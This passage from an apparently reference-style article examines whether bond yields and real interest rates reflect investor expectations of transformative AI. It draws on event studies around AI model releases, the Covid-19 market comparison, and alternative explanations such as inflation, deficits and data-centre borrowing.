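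However, a billionaire's extra spending on holidays would barely affect interest rates. The world saves about $30 trillion a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion a year would reduce that by about 0.003%. On this view, rates would rise only once tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their plans, and a low rate would reflect their beliefs rather than those of the best-informed investors.

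Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AI arrives. Anyone who refuses it must believe both that AI will take over very suddenly and that investors will never anticipate it. A reader of the appendix added that some people would value the winnings more if AI were close. For example, donors who hope to influence how AI turns out need money most then.

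Informed investors could still affect long-term rates by selling bonds they already own. A bondholder who thinks money will be worthless by 2040 should not own a bond that repays in 2055. She can sell it today and buy one-year bonds with the proceeds. If enough bondholders did this, long-term yields would rise at once, and none of them would need a later buyer to share their view. The objection does explain why informed investors would hesitate to make large bets with borrowed money, which a small group would have to do to move such a big market. Many owners of long bonds also don't want to trade on forecasts. Pension funds, for example, hold them to match the pensions they have promised to pay.

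### The Covid-19 comparison

If investors were slow to react to a pandemic, a familiar danger, they might react even more slowly to AI. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether investors were slow in early 2020. The Dow Jones share index levelled off in January and began to crash on 20 February. One commenter called this a rational response, three weeks before the general public became aware of the pandemic, around 12 March.

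A commenter who had written about the virus for Vox on 6 February disagreed. That day, her household was already discussing what to stock up on, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum had raised the alarm on 26 January. She thought prices should have started to move in early February, even if investors were not yet certain of a pandemic.

Someone else at first agreed that the market was slow, but changed his mind after checking a timeline of cases. He found that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. He concluded that investors had been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading internationally. Early alarm was also less common than people remembered. In a mid-January forecasting tournament among people from the same online community, only one participant thought it more likely than not that the virus would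 kill 10,000 people.

Even on the critics' account, markets reacted only two or three weeks late. But Covid-19 was an easy case, because new figures came out every day and a trader who was right could profit within a month. The episode suggests that prices move quickly once the evidence is clear, but we can infer little from it about whether investors can foresee an unprecedented change whose timing is unknown.

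### Bond yields around AI releases

A more direct test is to look at how bond prices move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Sixteen of those dates were in 2025. Their data cover ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of one to thirty years and inflation-linked ones with maturities of two to twenty.

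They measured the change in yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, then repeated this with 15 trading days on each side. The windows start before the release because news can leak. For example, the evaluator METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Many windows overlap, so they treated each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases near it.

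Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 days before the release.

The paper tests whether this could be chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measuring the change in yields around them. This assumes that companies choose release dates at random within a year. A second test avoids that assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, but it has to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

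The paper also splits the releases by how Metaculus users' predictions of when the first general AI system will appear changed. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. A final test checks whether yields fell most around the releases where the predicted date moved earlier by the most.

The table shows the resulting p-values. Each is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect. The paper corrects them for the number of bonds tested. The last column also corrects for testing two windows, using the paper's rule of doubling the smaller p-value.

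| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side | Both windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.078 |
| All | Shifted bond data | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Forecast moved closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Forecast moved closer | Shifted bond data | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Forecast moved further away | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1 |
| Forecast moved further away | Shifted bond data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
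| All | Size of forecast change against yield change | 0.003 | 0.441 | 0.006 |

The evidence for all releases together is only moderate. It is much stronger for releases that brought the forecast closer, though it weakens in the longer window. These declines kept their direction in tests that excluded any three releases, treated each period separately, or controlled for economic surprises and the tone of the news. They also remained significant for long-term bonds when the random dates came from days with other scheduled events, such as central bank meetings. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern.

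If the effect is real, bond investors respond to AI news, contrary to the claim that they never think about AI. But yields fell, whereas according to the 2023 argument they should rise on news that AI is closer.

In a simple model with σ = 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. For their estimate to fall that far, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 59% over thirty years, unless other news kept pushing it back up. It is very hard to believe that investors in 2022 thought the chance was that high. A change in the chance that money stops mattering should also affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally, but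 the ordinary ones gained more, which is further evidence against this explanation. Long-run inflation expectations may have fallen too.

Andrews and Farboodi do not choose between the remaining explanations. Investors may expect AI to slow consumption growth. Greater uncertainty plays little role in the model. The gains from AI may go to people who don't buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model, or to wealthy people who save more, as in Caballero's. AI may also make US government debt look safer.

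None of these explains why yields did not rise around the releases when the Metaculus forecast moved to a later date. The paper suggests that those releases may not have been bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

### Open and closed models

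Nearly all the models in that study are closed, so users can reach them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) added open-weight releases from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The January 2026 revision covers 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed, with windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release.

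| | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | Down 0.13–0.18 points (p ≤ 0.01) | Up 0.11–0.15 points (p = 0.04–0.08) | 0.27–0.30 points (p < 0.01) |
| 30-year inflation-linked yield | Down 0.07–0.10 points (p = 0.03–0.16) | Up 0.07–0.09 points (p = 0.08–0.19) | 0.15–0.18 points (p = 0.01–0.04) |

With all the releases combined, the effect is close to zero. The rise in yields around open-weight releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The gap between the two groups is the most robust result, but it shrinks by nearly half in inflation-linked bonds, so part of it reflects expected inflation rather than the real rate.

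The two kinds of model use similar technology, so beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive don't easily explain the gap. Björkegren found no clear difference between stronger and weaker models, or between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. That last result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, though his sample ends earlier and includes many more open models. One possible explanation he suggests is that open-weight models lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push rates up. The two groups of release dates may also have happened to coincide with different market movements.

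## What the rise in real rates since 2022 shows

The US thirty-year real rate has almost doubled since *AGI and the EMH* appeared, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3% in the second half of 2026. Expectations of transformative AI should raise it, but so should inflation, budget deficits and ordinary business borrowing, which were all prominent in the same years.

### The record

The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* gives official monthly averages up to May 2026. Halperin quoted the figure for 31 March 2026 in his Mercatus Center interview. The August and September figures come from *The Scott Bessent Trade* by the investment commentator David Kotok (2026) and from its second edition.

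| Date | US 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (average) | −0.44% |
| March 2022 (average) | −0.08% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| October 2023 (average) | 2.48% |
| September 2024 (average) | 1.93% |
| May 2025 (average) | 2.62% |
| 31 March 2026 | 2.75% |
| 20 August 2026 | 3.02% |
| 24 September 2026 | about 2.95% |

On 20 August the Treasury also auctioned thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). This was the highest yield at such an auction since October 2001, when buyers got 3.465%. The comparison covers fewer years of auctions than the dates suggest, because the Treasury then stopped selling these bonds until 2010 (Enna, *Will this week’s stellar 30-year TIPS auction attract investors?*, 2026).

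The ten-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.06% in July 2025 and 2.36% a year later (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*), and it reached 2.95% on 3 December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). About two-thirds of its rise since 2022 therefore came after July 2025. The thirty-year real rate was probably still near 3% in early December 2026. The ordinary thirty-year yield had fallen from a peak of 5.66% on 5 October to 5.30% on 23 November (Morningstar, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*), but that was still above its level for most of the year.

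The natural rate of interest is the short-term real rate in an economy at full strength with stable inflation. Researchers at the New York Fed estimate that it has risen about one percentage point since 2019 in the United States and other advanced economies (summarised in Bloomberg's *Government Bonds’ Shrinking Appeal Has Cost, New York Fed Says*, 2026). Purely American causes cannot explain a rise across so many countries.

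### Inflation and monetary policy

Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The timing of the first part of the rise supports this view, since the thirty-year real rate rose two percentage points between November 2021 and November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that period.

Inflation surged again in 2026. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after the US government announced sweeping tariffs on "Liberation Day" in April 2025, and again after the war between the United States and Iran began. In *Is It Real?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September 2026 was in real yields.

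Inflation raised real yields rather than expected inflation. This can happen when investors trust the central bank to bring inflation down, because they then expect it to hold short-term real rates high until it succeeds. Consumer prices rose 4.1% in the year to October 2026, yet in early December the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields was only 2.1 percentage points.

Tight monetary policy explains ten-year rates better than thirty-year rates. If investors expect short-term real rates to stay two percentage points above normal for three years, the average rises by 0.6 points over ten years but only 0.2 points over thirty. A rise of 1.4 points in the thirty-year rate needs a more lasting cause. Either investors expect higher real rates in the distant future, or they want a larger term premium, the extra yield that compensates them for the risk of holding long bonds.

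### A test of three kinds of news

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to find out which news explains the rise in the natural rate (r\*). They used four statistical models that take the daily prices of inflation-linked bonds and estimate the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The models remove the term premium, and two also correct for how hard the bonds are to sell.

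The two economists then listed 52 dates between 2020 and September 2025 on which investors learned something about future US budget deficits, such as official cost estimates for new laws and surprising election results. They also listed 26 dates of AI model releases, following Andrews and Farboodi. They took a window of three trading days around each date, from the day before to the day after, and added up the changes in r\* within those windows. They did the same around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. If news about deficits caused the rise, much of it should have happened in the windows around that news.

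The method produced a striking result in an earlier study by Sebastian Hillenbrand, which found that most of the fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in the three days around Federal Reserve meetings.

The table gives the change in r\* from its lowest point, in 2020 or 2021 depending on the model, to 30 September 2025.

| Days counted | Average change (percentage points) | Range across the four models |
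|---|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 | +0.96 to +1.47 |
| Around deficit news | +0.23 | +0.17 to +0.34 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 | −0.35 to −0.23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |

Deficit news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and that share is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall around AI releases is significant in three of the four models, but only at the 10% level in two of those. Across the three kinds of window combined, r\* fell by 0.28 points, so it must have risen by roughly 1.4 points on other days. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, such as changes in saving and the retreat from free trade.

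These results count against the idea that AI news pushed rates up, but only for news that arrived on the listed days. Investors may learn more about AI from company earnings calls, rumours and their own use of it, as the two economists acknowledge. The monetary policy result is limited in the same way, because inflation reports that change what investors expect of the central bank mostly come out between its meetings. The list of AI news also covers only four American companies, so it misses most of the open-weight releases around which Björkegren found yields rising. The data end before the last half-point of the rise in the thirty-year rate.

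### Budget deficits and the appeal of Treasury bonds

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about currency and bond markets, attributes the rise in yields almost entirely to the US budget deficit. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, compares how much each part of the economy saves and invests. Any part that invests more than it saves must borrow the difference from another part or from abroad. In the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance went from lending to borrowing, and for a few years they borrowed as much as the whole country borrowed from abroad. As of the first quarter of 2026, these companies still saved more than they invested, while the government borrowed heavily.

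This is useful evidence that AI investment had not used up the country's savings, but it does not show why interest rates moved. If companies once lent $500 billion a year to the rest of the economy and now lend $100 billion, other borrowers have $400 billion less available to them, and rates will rise even though companies are still net lenders. Measuring AI's effect requires comparing what companies lent with what they would have lent without AI. Brooks's data also end several months before the thirty-year real rate passed 3%.

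The size of the deficit effect is also uncertain. Official projections of US government debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP in the first half of the decade. Christensen and Rudebusch calculate that ordinary ten-year yields rose 0.65 percentage points in the windows around deficit news, or about 0.03 points for each extra 1% of GDP in debt, which agrees with earlier research. The effect on r\* was at most half as large.

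The New York Fed researchers favour a related explanation, in which investors no longer value government bonds as much for being safe and easy to sell. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, expressed a similar view, according to Metrobank's *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate*. He saw no remaining premium for owning Treasuries, given the state of US public finances. If buyers once accepted a yield one percentage point lower in exchange for that safety and now refuse to, the real yield rises by a point, even though nobody has changed their forecast of economic growth or of their own survival.

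### Borrowing to build data centres

AI companies' borrowing could itself be raising rates. In his March 2026 interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond sale of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a high credit rating, and said such borrowing was probably already pushing up interest rates. When the ordinary thirty-year Treasury yield passed 5.61% in September, The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) named heavy corporate debt sales as a cause, alongside worries about inflation.

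The lenders need not expect anything dramatic. Suppose a company thinks a data centre will return 12% a year and offers to borrow at 6%, when other safe borrowers pay 5%. A saver who expects her own income to grow by 2% a year will accept the 6% if she trusts the company to repay. To raise the money, the company must outbid home buyers, other businesses and the government, or persuade people to spend less this year, and both require a higher rate.

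The Ramsey rule still applies, because lending changes the growth of consumption. If households spend 2% less than usual this year in order to lend, and return to normal next year, their spending grows two points faster than it otherwise would. With σ = 1, that raises the one-year real rate by two points. Spread over thirty years, the same catch-up adds less than 0.1 points to annual growth. A building boom should therefore affect thirty-year rates much less than short ones, unless investors expect it to continue for a long time. In practice the effect on long-term yields may be larger, because many lenders prefer certain maturities and a large supply of new long bonds must be sold to those willing to hold them.

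Rates that rise for this reason reflect optimism about AI among the companies that borrow. These companies may expect large profits over the next ten years without expecting the world economy to grow by 30% a year.

Central bankers disagree about the overall effect. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, argues that AI will increase the demand for capital and lead households to save less because they expect higher wages. In 2025 he modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate (r\*) because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower interest rates for some time. The bond investor PIMCO doubts that AI is raising the natural rate, because long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news (*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*).

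### How good news about AI could lower Treasury yields

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation for those falls that does not require investors to be pessimistic about AI. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, they point out that a government repays its debt from future surpluses of taxes over spending. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, but spending hardly changes. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and retirees' Social Security payments rise with prices rather than wages. According to official US budget estimates, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents.

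Faster growth therefore makes US debt safer. The three economists calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of the debt. They say this would lower ordinary Treasury yields by 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in, though elsewhere in the same post they say 1.0 points. Either effect is very large for such a small change in growth. The ordinary ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.066 points in three days around 17 AI releases. On their estimates, investors could have produced this fall by raising their forecasts of annual growth by less than 0.01 points per release.

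The argument works best for ordinary bonds. The paper attributes about two-fifths of the 1.0-point fall to lower expected inflation, which does not affect inflation-linked yields, and most of the rest to a smaller term premium. Christensen and Rudebusch removed the term premium and still found that r\* fell around AI releases. Björkegren saw similar movements in corporate bonds. A change in the government's finances would not obviously cause those movements, although companies' borrowing costs tend to follow the government's.

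By making US debt safer, AI could at most remove whatever extra yield investors now demand because they worry about public finances, whereas Cotra's forecast alone adds about three percentage points to real rates in the essay's model. Better public finances could therefore hide the effect of a modest improvement in expected growth, but probably not that of a widespread belief that explosive growth is near. Congress might also use the gains to cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

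### The "AI scare" of October 2026

Bad news about AI has also lowered yields. On 15 October 2026, the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by 0.10 points to 5.43% (Yardeni 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Two inflation reports that week had been worse than expected, which would normally raise yields. But bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, and the research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 but were on course for $3.6 trillion.

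Yardeni thinks investors lowered their forecasts of economic growth because they feared the AI boom would slow. If so, the boom caused part of the earlier rise in yields. But investors may instead have expected AI companies to borrow less, or moved money out of risky AI debt into Treasuries. Neither explanation requires investors to have a view on transformative AI. The fall in yields is hard to reconcile with Kung, Lustig and Paron's argument, since worse prospects for AI should have made US debt look less safe.

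The episode was also brief. Morningstar's figures imply that the thirty-year yield kept falling until about 22 October, but by 13 November it had risen to 5.48%, higher than on the day of the scare. These are all nominal yields, so they do not show how much of the movement was in real rates.

### Predictions and the bet against bonds

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in March 2024 that real interest rates would rise. The thirty-year real rate averaged 2.09% that month and has risen since, whatever the cause.

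Halperin said in March 2026 that real rates of 2.75% were the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, and nothing like what one would see if markets shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco. Those people were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the idea that another industrial revolution was coming soon. He thought financial markets did not predict one with any strong confidence. He and his co-authors kept their theory in the June 2026 version of their paper.

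This reference's own rough calculation quantifies his point. If AI caused the whole rise in the thirty-year real rate from 1.6% to 3%, and investors had previously given transformative AI no chance, the shortcut formula implies a probability of 1 − e^(−0.42), or 34%, that it arrives within thirty years. If AI caused only a quarter of the rise, the probability is 10%. For the ten-year rate, again assuming AI caused the whole rise, the same method gives about 13% within ten years. A 50% chance within five years should have added at least 5.5 points to the ten-year rate, four times its actual increase.

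One in three is only a rough upper limit, because other forces may have been pulling rates down. Christensen and Rudebusch note that ageing populations still seem to be lowering them. If so, AI would have had to raise rates by more than 1.4 points to produce the observed rise.

Anyone who bet against long-term bonds when the essay appeared has probably made money. A fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 28% of its price if real rates rose by 1.4 points, by this reference's arithmetic, or closer to 24% by an exact calculation. These figures exclude interest and the cost of the short position, which can be considerable. The thirty-year bond that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 fell from about 98 to 88 per 100 of inflation-adjusted principal in six months. Inflation raised the principal by 3% over the same period. A short seller would have owed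 the bond's lender that increase plus the interest, but could have earned interest on the cash from the sale.

The return also depended on when the trade began. A trader who opened the same position in October 2023, at a real rate of 2.48%, would have been down about 11% by September 2024, when the rate had fallen to 1.93%.
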